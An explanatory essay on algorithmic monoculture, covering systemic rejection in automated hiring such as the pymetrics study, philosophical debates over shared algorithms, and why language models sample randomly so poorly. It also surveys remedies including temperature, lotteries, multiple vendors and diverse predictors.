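To see whether systemic rejection is common in hiring generally, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which used a mix of human and automated screening. About a quarter of the applications led to a call or message from the employer.

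If employers had decided independently, about 33.3% of the fictitious applicants with four applications would have heard from nobody. The actual figure was 28.9%. Among those with ten applications, the expected figure was 6.4% and the actual figure was 3.2%. Across all numbers of applications, the results did not differ significantly from what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

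After four applications, 29% of the fictitious applicants had received no calls from employers, while 10% of the pymetrics applicants had received no recommendations. The first figure is higher because a call was harder to get than a recommendation. The pymetrics results are notable only when compared with what would be expected by chance.

An important weakness of this comparison is that Kline and his co-authors designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing to employers, apart from the characteristics they were studying. Real applicants differ much more, and the example with well-qualified and less qualified people shows that such differences alone can double the rate of systemic rejection. Independent results for similar applicants therefore do not show that separate employers would also disagree about a more varied group.

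The experiment did not usually send identical CVs to several companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated CVs as one person's if they matched on name, race, gender and several other characteristics, even if details such as the home address differed. A stronger test would put the same real applicants through both a single vendor and several unrelated ones. Bana told Smith that the pymetrics study contains no causal evidence.

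### Jobs they never applied for

Perhaps some people received no recommendation only because they applied for unsuitable jobs. Researchers normally can't check this, because nobody knows what would have happened to an application a person never sent. But pymetrics' models are deterministic, so running someone's stored game results through the model for a job they didn't apply for gives the exact recommendation they would have received.

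At the researchers' request, pymetrics did this for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and 495 models. Because its systems had changed, the company could produce results for only 939 of the applicants. All of them received recommendations from at least one model, and the least successful received them from 52, or about 11%.

But nobody applies for 495 kinds of job. If the least successful applicant chose 25 of these models at random, there would still be about a 6% chance that all 25 rejected them. For an applicant with an average rejection rate, the chance would be practically zero.

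Bommasani and colleagues then considered a more realistic set of jobs for each person. They started with the models that had assessed that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with one of those models. This increased the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. When the researchers drew models at random from these sets, people needed 25 applications for the rate of systemic rejection to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

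The simulation suggests that everyone would have passed pymetrics's screening for at least one job, but that some people would have had to apply very widely to get past this first stage. In her interview with Smith, Bana advised job seekers to vary the jobs, industries and places they apply to, because more applications through the same system may not produce new evaluations. She added that a personal referral can sometimes bypass the algorithm.

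### From recommendations to jobs

The pymetrics records end with the recommendation, so they do not show whom employers interviewed or hired, or whether someone with ten rejections found a job another way. The researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because positions received 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read. The pressure to screen automatically has probably increased since then. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as in 2022.

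Some employers may have used the scores more flexibly. Some clients received three or five categories instead of a yes or no. Earlier research cited in the study found that recruiters shortlist between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking when there are fewer applications.

The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they cannot tell how many rejections were mistakes. This matters because Creel and Hellman object to arbitrary exclusion. A person rejected from ten jobs they could not do has a weaker complaint than one who could have done all ten. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

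Small racial differences in recommendation rates add up over several applications. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. If four employers made independent decisions at these rates, all four would reject 3.0% of White applicants and 5.1% of Black applicants. The gap was larger at about 11% of positions, where the models recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful racial group. 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions.

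### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing an algorithm excludes more people from work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, ten people are left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though sharing one can change which ten. Peng and Garg make the same point in their work on matching markets.

In Hedden and Raghavan's example, three candidates, A, B and C, compete for two jobs. Firm 1 hires its favourite, and Firm 2 then hires whichever of the other two it prefers. If we know nothing about the algorithms, every ranking is equally likely.

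If the firms share an algorithm, they all use the same ranking, which can be any of six. C goes without a job only if C is last, which happens in two of the six (ABC and BAC), so the probability is one in three.

If the firms use separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. C goes without a job in two situations:

- Firm 1 hires A, and Firm 2 prefers B to C. Two of Firm 1's rankings put A at the top, and three of Firm 2's put B above C, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
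- Firm 1 hires B, and Firm 2 prefers A to C. This also gives 6 pairs.

The total is 12 of 36, again one in three.

With separate algorithms, C can miss out even if neither algorithm ranks C last. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates ACB and Firm 2 ranks them BCA, the firms hire A and B.

Separate algorithms let more people pass at least one employer's screening, but they don't put more people in work if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose 1,000 people apply to all three employers in the earlier example, who each reject half of all applicants. If the employers decide independently, 875 people pass at least once, compared with 500 if they all make the same decisions. Separate algorithms would put 375 more people in work if everyone who passed got a job, which is why they seem to exclude fewer people. But as Hedden and Raghavan point out, this assumes that there are more jobs under polyculture. If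 the three employers have 300 jobs between them and fill them all, 700 people go without in either case.

The pymetrics study and the fixed-number argument are compatible because they describe different stages of hiring. Applicants passed the first stage if they scored above 0.5, and there was no limit on how many could pass. The employers then chose from those who passed to fill a limited number of jobs. A shared algorithm can therefore reject more people at the first stage without increasing unemployment.

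The number of jobs filled may not be completely fixed. An employer might leave a position empty if too few applicants pass the screen, or if employers all pursue the same candidates and its search fails. Hedden and Raghavan accept the second possibility as a small exception.

The fixed-number argument is weaker for lending. A bank with enough money can approve every customer who meets its standard, so refusing one person does not usually free a loan for someone else. If five banks share a mistaken pass mark, the total number of borrowers can fall.

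When some people are rejected repeatedly, others are accepted repeatedly. *Один ИИ для всех работодателей оказался не так опасен, как считалось* (Antipov, 2026) describes a modelling study in which the top candidates sometimes received several offers and could ask for higher pay.

### The value of being considered

Creel replies to the fixed-number argument in a later manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss. She argues that applicants have a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. By this standard, the 375 additional people who pass at least one screen gain something, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

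Creel bases this argument on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which the acceptability of an arrangement depends on whether the people affected could reasonably reject it. She thinks that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a practical, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just shift it to others. She favours adding some randomness to each employer's screening.

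Hedden and Raghavan compare screening to a sports league with playoffs. A team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They argue that applicants likewise had a chance while they were preparing their applications or playing the screening games. They accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, and that human consideration might be valuable in itself, but they care mainly about who gets the job.

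The sports comparison fits a single application better than a series of them. A team starts each season afresh, while a pymetrics applicant could apply for ten jobs with the same set of results. Human consideration also has practical value if a recruiter can notice the algorithm's mistakes, because it may then change who gets the job, even though the number of jobs stays the same.

Hedden and Raghavan mostly set this possibility aside by studying a market in which algorithms rank all the candidates and make every decision. They reason that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. This does not fully answer Creel's argument, because such a market has no stage with human decision-makers from which an algorithm could exclude anyone.

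Another version of the objection is that a fixed, shared ranking makes each candidate's chance of getting the job itself either 0 or 1, while separate rankings give more people a chance in between. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate deterministic algorithms also fix the result once the firms' hiring order is set. A shared algorithm, on the other hand, can include randomness or change over time.

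They also argue that intermediate chances are not always fairer. Suppose fairness requires chances in proportion to merit, and two candidates for one job should have chances of 90% and 10%. Giving the job to the stronger candidate for certain puts each candidate's chance 10 percentage points from the ideal, while tossing a coin puts it 40 points away. This argument depends on the algorithm identifying the stronger candidate. If it picks the weaker one, each chance is 90 points from the ideal. Creel and Hellman are mainly concerned with people whom an algorithm misjudges in this way.

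### The same people year after year

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, it matters whether the same people miss out each time. Suppose ten people compete for nine one-year jobs every year for ten years. If a different person misses out each year, everyone is unemployed for one year. If the same person always misses out, that person is unemployed for all ten. Total unemployment is the same, but one long period is probably more harmful than ten short ones. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes later interviews less likely.

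Hedden and Raghavan question whether monoculture makes this pattern more likely. In one of their examples, Firm 1 hires first and ranks three candidates ABC, while Firm 2 ranks them CBA. Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires C. The next year, both rankings reverse, so Firm 1 hires C and Firm 2 hires A. B is unemployed in both years.

Suppose the firms share the ranking ABC and it also reverses in the second year. They hire A and B in the first year, then C and B in the second. B has a job in both years, and A and C are each unemployed for one year. Here the shared ranking spreads unemployment more evenly.

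Hedden and Raghavan add that a polyculture that is good at identifying the best candidates may keep choosing the same people, because people's abilities change slowly. Their examples show that both a monoculture and a polyculture can exclude someone repeatedly, but they don't show which does so more often in practice.

Whether an applicant keeps being rejected depends largely on how quickly the information they give the algorithm can change. Hedden and Raghavan address the worry that monoculture prevents people from learning from a rejection and doing better next time. They argue that this applies only to a caricature of monoculture, in which the algorithm looks only at features people can't change, and that a better algorithm would take account of changes such as new qualifications. But pymetrics stored game results for up to 330 days, so an applicant could do little to improve them for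 much of a year.

### When correlation differs between groups

A shared algorithm might also exclude a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan consider 100 candidates for 90 jobs, each at a different firm. If a shared algorithm ranks every member of a group in the bottom ten, none of them gets a job. Under polyculture, people can miss out without being near the bottom of any ranking. It is therefore misleading to compare the two systems by noting that 90 separate algorithms seem far less likely to all rank the whole group in the bottom ten.

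Whether sharing one algorithm is safer than using several depends on which algorithms are available. If each is extremely biased against some group, sharing one guarantees that a group will be excluded, while using several might give someone from every group a job. If none is that biased, sharing one guarantees that no group will be completely excluded, while using several does not. Hedden and Raghavan do not think either assumption is obviously more realistic.

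*Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022, revised 2025) shows how an inequality less extreme than the complete exclusion of a group can arise even if every decision-maker treats the groups equally. The paper studies college admissions, where each college gives each student a score. Two groups can have the same distribution of scores at each college, but a student's scores at different colleges may be more closely correlated in one group than in the other.

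A simplified example shows the effect. Two colleges together have places for half of all students, and the students belong to two groups of equal size. Every student applies to both colleges, and half prefer each one. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both colleges admit students above the same cut-off, c. Students in Group 1 get the same score at both colleges, so a share c of them fail at both. Students in Group 2 get independent scores, so only c² of them do. Half of all students must go without a place, which means that:

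(c + c²) / 2 = 0.5

The solution is a cut-off of about 0.62. The table compares this with the cases where both groups have independent scores or both have identical scores.

| Scores at the two colleges | Cut-off | Group 1 without a place | Group 2 without a place | Students who get their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for both groups | 0.71 | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| Identical for Group 1 only | 0.62 | 62% | 38% | 38% |
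| Identical for both groups | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In every row, half of all students go without a place, because the number of places is fixed. But when only Group 1's scores are identical, its members are much more likely to go without one, because they effectively have one chance while Group 2's members have two separate chances.

Correlation also helps more students get into their favourite college, because when the same students pass at both colleges, the colleges have to lower their cut-offs to fill their places. Castera and colleagues proved that increasing the correlation between the colleges' scores for one group gives more students in every group their first choice, but leaves more of that group, and fewer of the others, without a place. A student does best when their own scores are independent and everyone else's are correlated.

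Their proofs assume that cut-offs fall as correlation rises. They showed that this always holds for two colleges, and for more colleges if the market is symmetric. For other cases, they relied on simulations.

Such differences can come from ordinary admission rules. In Chile, applicants get priority at a school that a sibling attends. In 2023, 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students had this priority, compared with 15.6% of other students. A student usually has a sibling at only one school, so the priority makes schools differ more in how they rank that student.

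Shared algorithms could have a similar effect if their data are more informative about one group than another. An audit of a single employer would not detect this effect. In the middle row of the table, 38% of each group scores above the cut-off at each college, so neither college appears to treat the groups differently. Detecting the inequality requires following the same people across both colleges.

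## How can harmful agreement be reduced?

Two users can get different results only if their algorithm chooses at random, their inputs differ, or they use different algorithms. Every remedy for harmful agreement relies on at least one of these. The simplest remedy for users of language models is to raise the temperature, but this often reduces agreement less than they might expect.

### Temperature

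A language model's probabilities for the next token come from scores, which the software divides by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If n possible answers have probabilities p₁ to pₙ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the first answer has probability:

p₁^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

If Assistant X's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Doubling the temperature instead takes the square root of each probability and rescales in the same way.

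| Temperature | Paris | Tokyo | Rome | Self-agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

At still higher temperatures, the rate approaches one third, the minimum for three answers.

Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment at the lowest and highest temperatures that each model allowed. At the highest temperatures, copies of a model agreed less often in all three arms, so they did better when they had to differ and worse when they had to match. The lowest temperatures had the opposite effects. Even at the highest temperatures, people were better than models at giving different answers and worse at giving the same one.

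These results cover only ten of the 16 models. Of the other six, three produced unintelligible text at extreme temperatures, two did not allow such settings, and one was no longer available. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) had similar trouble when they asked models to flip coins in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*. When the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.5, the share of unusable replies increased from 10% to 45% for GPT-4 and from 17% to 80% for Llama 3.1.

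Temperature also has little effect when a model strongly favours one answer. If the scores of the top two answers differ by g, the first is e^(g/T) times as likely as the second at temperature T. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A all 200 times. On some tasks of this kind, the top two scores differed by more than 14. With a difference of 14, the favoured answer would still be about 1,100 times as likely at a temperature of 2, the highest the provider allows. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

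Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that a model that reasons before answering may have settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning. If it has, evening out the odds for the final token changes little.

### Why models choose badly at random

Drawing tokens at random produces a fair coin flip only if the model gives heads and tails equal probabilities. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that models usually don't. Llama 3 answered "heads" every time at temperatures up to 1.0, and 97% of the time at 1.5. People have a milder form of this bias, starting about 80% of their imagined sequences with heads.

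Longer sequences were no better. When asked to flip 20 coins, Llama 3 started with heads, tails, heads, heads about 97% of the time. Two users would therefore get the same first four flips about 95% of the time, compared with 6% for real coins. The models had probably not memorised such sequences, because Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched large collections of web text and found almost no genuine examples.

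Much of the bias seems to come from instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant that follows requests. Gu and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave each digit when asked for a random one from 0 to 9. The assistant version of OLMo 3 gave 69% to the digit 3, while the untuned version gave no digit more than 14%. At these probabilities, two copies of the assistant would agree about 51% of the time and two copies of the untuned version about 11%, close to the minimum of 10%.

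*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, and in every pair the tuned model chose numbers less evenly. Jang and colleagues added varying fractions of the parameter changes from this training to a model. In both model families they tested, the model moved further from the requested probabilities as they added more of the changes.

Better prompts don't solve the problem. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of attempts when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of attempts. They also tried seven other prompt changes, including examples and step-by-step instructions for drawing at random, and none came close to producing the right probabilities.

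Language models often fail to choose randomly when asked, but not in every task. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions, with a separate request for each number. Ten models failed the statistical test for every distribution. However, *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models chose four-digit PINs almost evenly, although many were heavily biased when flipping coins or choosing from a small range.

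An adversary can exploit predictable choices. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the guard inspects each server will choose the one it inspects least. This attack would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random guard, but between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the Gemini models.

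### Listing answers before choosing

Models might agree too often because they can generate only a few answers. To test this, Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 models to list 100 valid answers to each question, or all valid answers for questions about months and letters. They then gave each model its own list and told it to pick one answer uniformly at random.

The models easily produced long lists, and choosing from a list reduced agreement considerably. Two copies of a model agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% in the divergence arm. Two different models agreed 3% of the time, compared with 8% in the divergence arm and 4% for people.

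The models evidently still chose some items on their lists more often than others. If they had chosen uniformly at random from identical lists of this length, copies would have agreed only about 2% of the time, averaged over the twelve questions.

Copies of a model agreed less often when only one of them chose from a list. Pairing the list answers with the same model's answers from the divergence arm gave an agreement rate of 4%. The two copies had different instructions, so one picked a favourite from its list while the other looked for something obscure. Strangers can't easily arrange to use different methods, because neither knows which one the other will use.

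The test shows that models can differ much more than they do when they are simply told to differ. However, this requires a longer exchange, with up to a hundred answers that the user does not need.

An ordinary program could make the final choice instead. Van Koevering and Kleinberg recommend this for anything that needs real randomness, such as a lottery or a randomised trial. It also works when the options should have unequal chances, because the model can state the probabilities and the program can draw from them. Models are much better at stating probabilities than at following them. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probabilities themselves, an average of only 3 percentage points of probability would have had to move to correct the distribution, compared with 52 points when it had to draw one answer at a time.

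### Personas and private inputs

Another way to vary a model's answers is to give it a persona, such as a 31-year-old teacher. Ballestero and colleagues created 50 personas from the age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education of their human subjects. With these personas, copies of a model agreed less often in every arm of the experiment, but people still did better when the goal was to differ. When two different models were paired, personas did not help them differ and made them worse at coordinating.

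Giving a model a persona reduces agreement only if it changes the answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o opinion survey questions under different personas. For 57% of the combinations of persona and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. Two users with the same persona would usually still agree, and two with different personas would agree whenever the question had the same obvious answer for both. Personas can also make an answer less useful. For example, someone who wants a strong password has no reason to want one that a teacher would choose.

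Simply asking a model to be different has limited effect because two copies that receive this request still have the same algorithm and the same input. They can do no better than choosing evenly at random among the options, and they usually favor some options over others.

A private random number avoids the uneven choice. Suppose each user's software secretly draws a number from 1 to 10, and the model has to return the option with that number from a fixed list of ten. Two users agree exactly 10% of the time, even if the model is deterministic and has a strong favourite. As in the divergence game, this works even if only one of the two users does it.

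Assigning roles can work even better. If a company runs two copies of an agent, it can tell one to use the odd-numbered options and the other to use the even-numbered ones, so that they never match. The advantage grows with the number of agents. Ten agents that each draw at random from 100 options all choose different ones only 63% of the time, but ten agents with separate roles always do. However, somebody has to assign the roles, which is easy within a company but not among strangers.

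The random number has to come from outside the model. Some methods have the model write a random string and base its choice on it. But *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested favoured some characters over others in such strings, so choices based directly on them would also be biased. Claude Opus 4.6's repeated passwords show that even a whole 16-character string can recur.

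Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models can convert a random number they are given into a choice with the required probabilities, though they may fail if the conversion is complicated. Models therefore seem to have trouble producing randomness rather than using it.

Choosing at random has no downside for passwords, where every option is equally good, but it may send someone to a worse restaurant. Choosing from a shorter list of good restaurants reduces this risk but makes two people more likely to choose the same place.

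Users can try to reduce agreement by switching to a different model, which doesn't require a random number. In the divergence arm, different models agreed much less often than copies of the same model did. But users can't know which models other people have chosen, and models from different companies often favour the same answers.

### Lotteries for scarce resources

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that a lottery is often a fairer way to hand out jobs, grants or medical treatment than always choosing the people with the highest scores. People may object to leaving these decisions to chance.

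One argument for weighted lotteries comes from the philosopher John Broome. He holds that people can have claims to a good because they need or deserve it, and that a slightly stronger claim should not completely override a weaker one. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of receiving it. A weighted lottery gives each person a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim.

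They also argue that scores are uncertain, for example because the data included few people like a particular applicant. A lottery makes it less likely that every organisation will turn down someone the scores underrate.

Suppose three people have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to a single place. The claims add up to 2, so their chances in a weighted lottery are 45%, 30% and 25%. If four organisations each offer one such place and always pick the person with the strongest claim, the third person never gets one. If each organisation holds its own weighted lottery instead, the third person misses out on all four places with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The draws have to be independent, because if one vendor held a single lottery and sent the result to all four organisations, that probability would be 75%.

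But lotteries sometimes pass over better candidates. Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected to Broome that a lottery can itself be very unfair when one person's claim is much stronger than another's. Few people would want a patient with a 1% chance of survival to win a kidney over one with a 99% chance.

Jain and colleagues therefore also propose partial lotteries. With 20 places, for example, the ten strongest candidates would get places automatically, and the next 20 would enter a weighted lottery for the other ten. In one simulation, where a quarter of applicants were selected, a partial lottery lowered selected applicants' expected success rate by about two percentage points. But when there were at least three organisations, the share of applicants rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%.

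In these simulations, several organisations could offer the same person a place. This is realistic for job interviews but not for full-time jobs. When the number of full-time jobs is fixed, a lottery changes who misses out but not how many people do.

Using a lottery can make selection only slightly less accurate when predictions are already poor. Jain and colleagues used Swiss data to simulate choosing who gets help finding work, aiming to reach people who would otherwise be unemployed for at least a year. Even without a lottery, only about 63% of the people with the highest predicted risk were unemployed that long.

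They then trained 11 versions of each model on different samples of the data. People selected by all 11 versions got a place, and those selected by only some entered a lottery, with better odds if more versions had selected them. With one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery of the same size among people near the cut-off score lowered it to 63.7%. Randomising where the models disagree therefore lowers the success rate less than randomising where the scores are close.

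Hedden and Raghavan question whether fairness requires a lottery. They note that Broome relies mostly on intuition for his view that weaker claims deserve some chance, and suggest that fairness may only require giving the good to those with the strongest claims. This reply is more persuasive when an organisation can measure the claims accurately. If two scores differ by less than their likely error, the organisation doesn't know whose claim is stronger.

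Jain and colleagues don't support lotteries everywhere. A criminal court should decide each case on its own evidence, because defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals. They also don't think the natural inconsistency of human decisions can replace a lottery, since prejudice can still lead to bad outcomes for the same groups.

### Using several vendors

Employers could also reduce agreement by buying their algorithms from different vendors. Many now use the same vendor. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the hiring vendor HireVue. Hedden and Raghavan quote a proposal to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending.

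A rule like this could increase the number of vendors without making their decisions much more independent, because different vendors may build on the same pretrained model. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues show why this matters. Suppose a vendor's system wrongly rejects a particular applicant 40% of the time if it uses one pretrained model, and never if it uses another. If the vendor is equally likely to use either model, it wrongly rejects the applicant 20% of the time overall.

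If three vendors each choose a pretrained model independently, all three wrongly reject the applicant with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%. If they all share one, the probability is:

0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5 × 0³ = 3.2%

Sharing the pretrained model makes this four times as likely, even though each vendor is just as accurate as before and does the rest of its training separately.

Vendors can also produce similar results because they use the same information. At pymetrics, for example, a different model would still have scored the same stored game results. To get a real second opinion, an employer may have to pay for a new test or interview as well as a new vendor. Combining several vendors' scores could be more accurate, but employers who all used the same combination would share its remaining mistakes.

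### Training predictors to make different mistakes

Cohen and colleagues study whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate predictors that rarely all fail on the same person. The predictors can still agree on almost everyone, as long as at least one of them is right about each person, so this goal differs from reducing agreement in general.

The simplest method is to train each predictor on a separate part of the data. If each predictor is wrong about a person with probability q, then all k predictors are wrong about that person with probability qᵏ. But each predictor learns from less data, which will usually make it less accurate.

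Dividing the data between predictors can still be worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier proof for an idealised case where some available rule classifies everyone correctly. If two predictors are trained on separate halves of the data, the bound on how often both are wrong about the same person is smaller than the worst-case error of one predictor trained on all the data, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

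The other method is to train on the same data several times with different random seeds. It works if the mistakes come mostly from the seed rather than the data. Cohen and colleagues formalise this condition using pointwise replicability. A training method has this property if, with the seed fixed, two fresh datasets lead to the same prediction about any given person with probability at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is small.

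Replicability sounds like the opposite of what is needed, since it makes predictions more consistent. But it makes them consistent across datasets, and different seeds can still lead to different predictions. If q is below one half, at most a share 2q of the seeds usually give the wrong prediction about a person. On most datasets, at most another √ρ of the seeds depart from their usual prediction. A new seed is therefore wrong with probability at most 2q + √ρ, and k independent seeds are all wrong with probability at most:

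(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets. For example, if q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the probability that three predictors all fail is at most 0.2³ = 0.8% on at least 90% of datasets. On the rest, all three might fail together.

This method can need a lot of data because the amount required for replicability grows roughly as 1/ρ² or faster. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the data unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

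Neither method can make up for missing information. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with an unusual work history, and that a predictor can learn to recognise the group only from an example. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants contains nobody from this group about 37% of the time, and then every predictor trained on it may reject the whole group. Reducing that probability to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the data required must grow with the logarithm of 1 divided by the acceptable failure rate, as it does here.

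These results are mathematical and cover only yes-or-no predictions with a definite right answer. Applying them to competing employers would also raise a practical problem, because someone would have to hold the data and decide which vendor trains on which part.

### When users need to match

Most of these remedies reduce agreement whether or not it is harmful. In the two simple games, they lower the success rate in one game by exactly as much as they raise it in the other. If Assistant X's temperature rises from 1 to 2, two users who need different cities succeed 61% of the time instead of 46%, but two who need the same city succeed 39% of the time instead of 54%.

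Training predictors not to make the same mistakes mostly avoids this trade-off, because they can still agree on correct answers. Other remedies are safer when applied only to tasks where people need different answers. For example, a chat assistant could use a random-number tool for passwords and leave its other answers unchanged. If it also chose meeting places at random, two friends who lost each other in Paris and asked it where to meet would probably go to different landmarks instead of both going to the Eiffel Tower.
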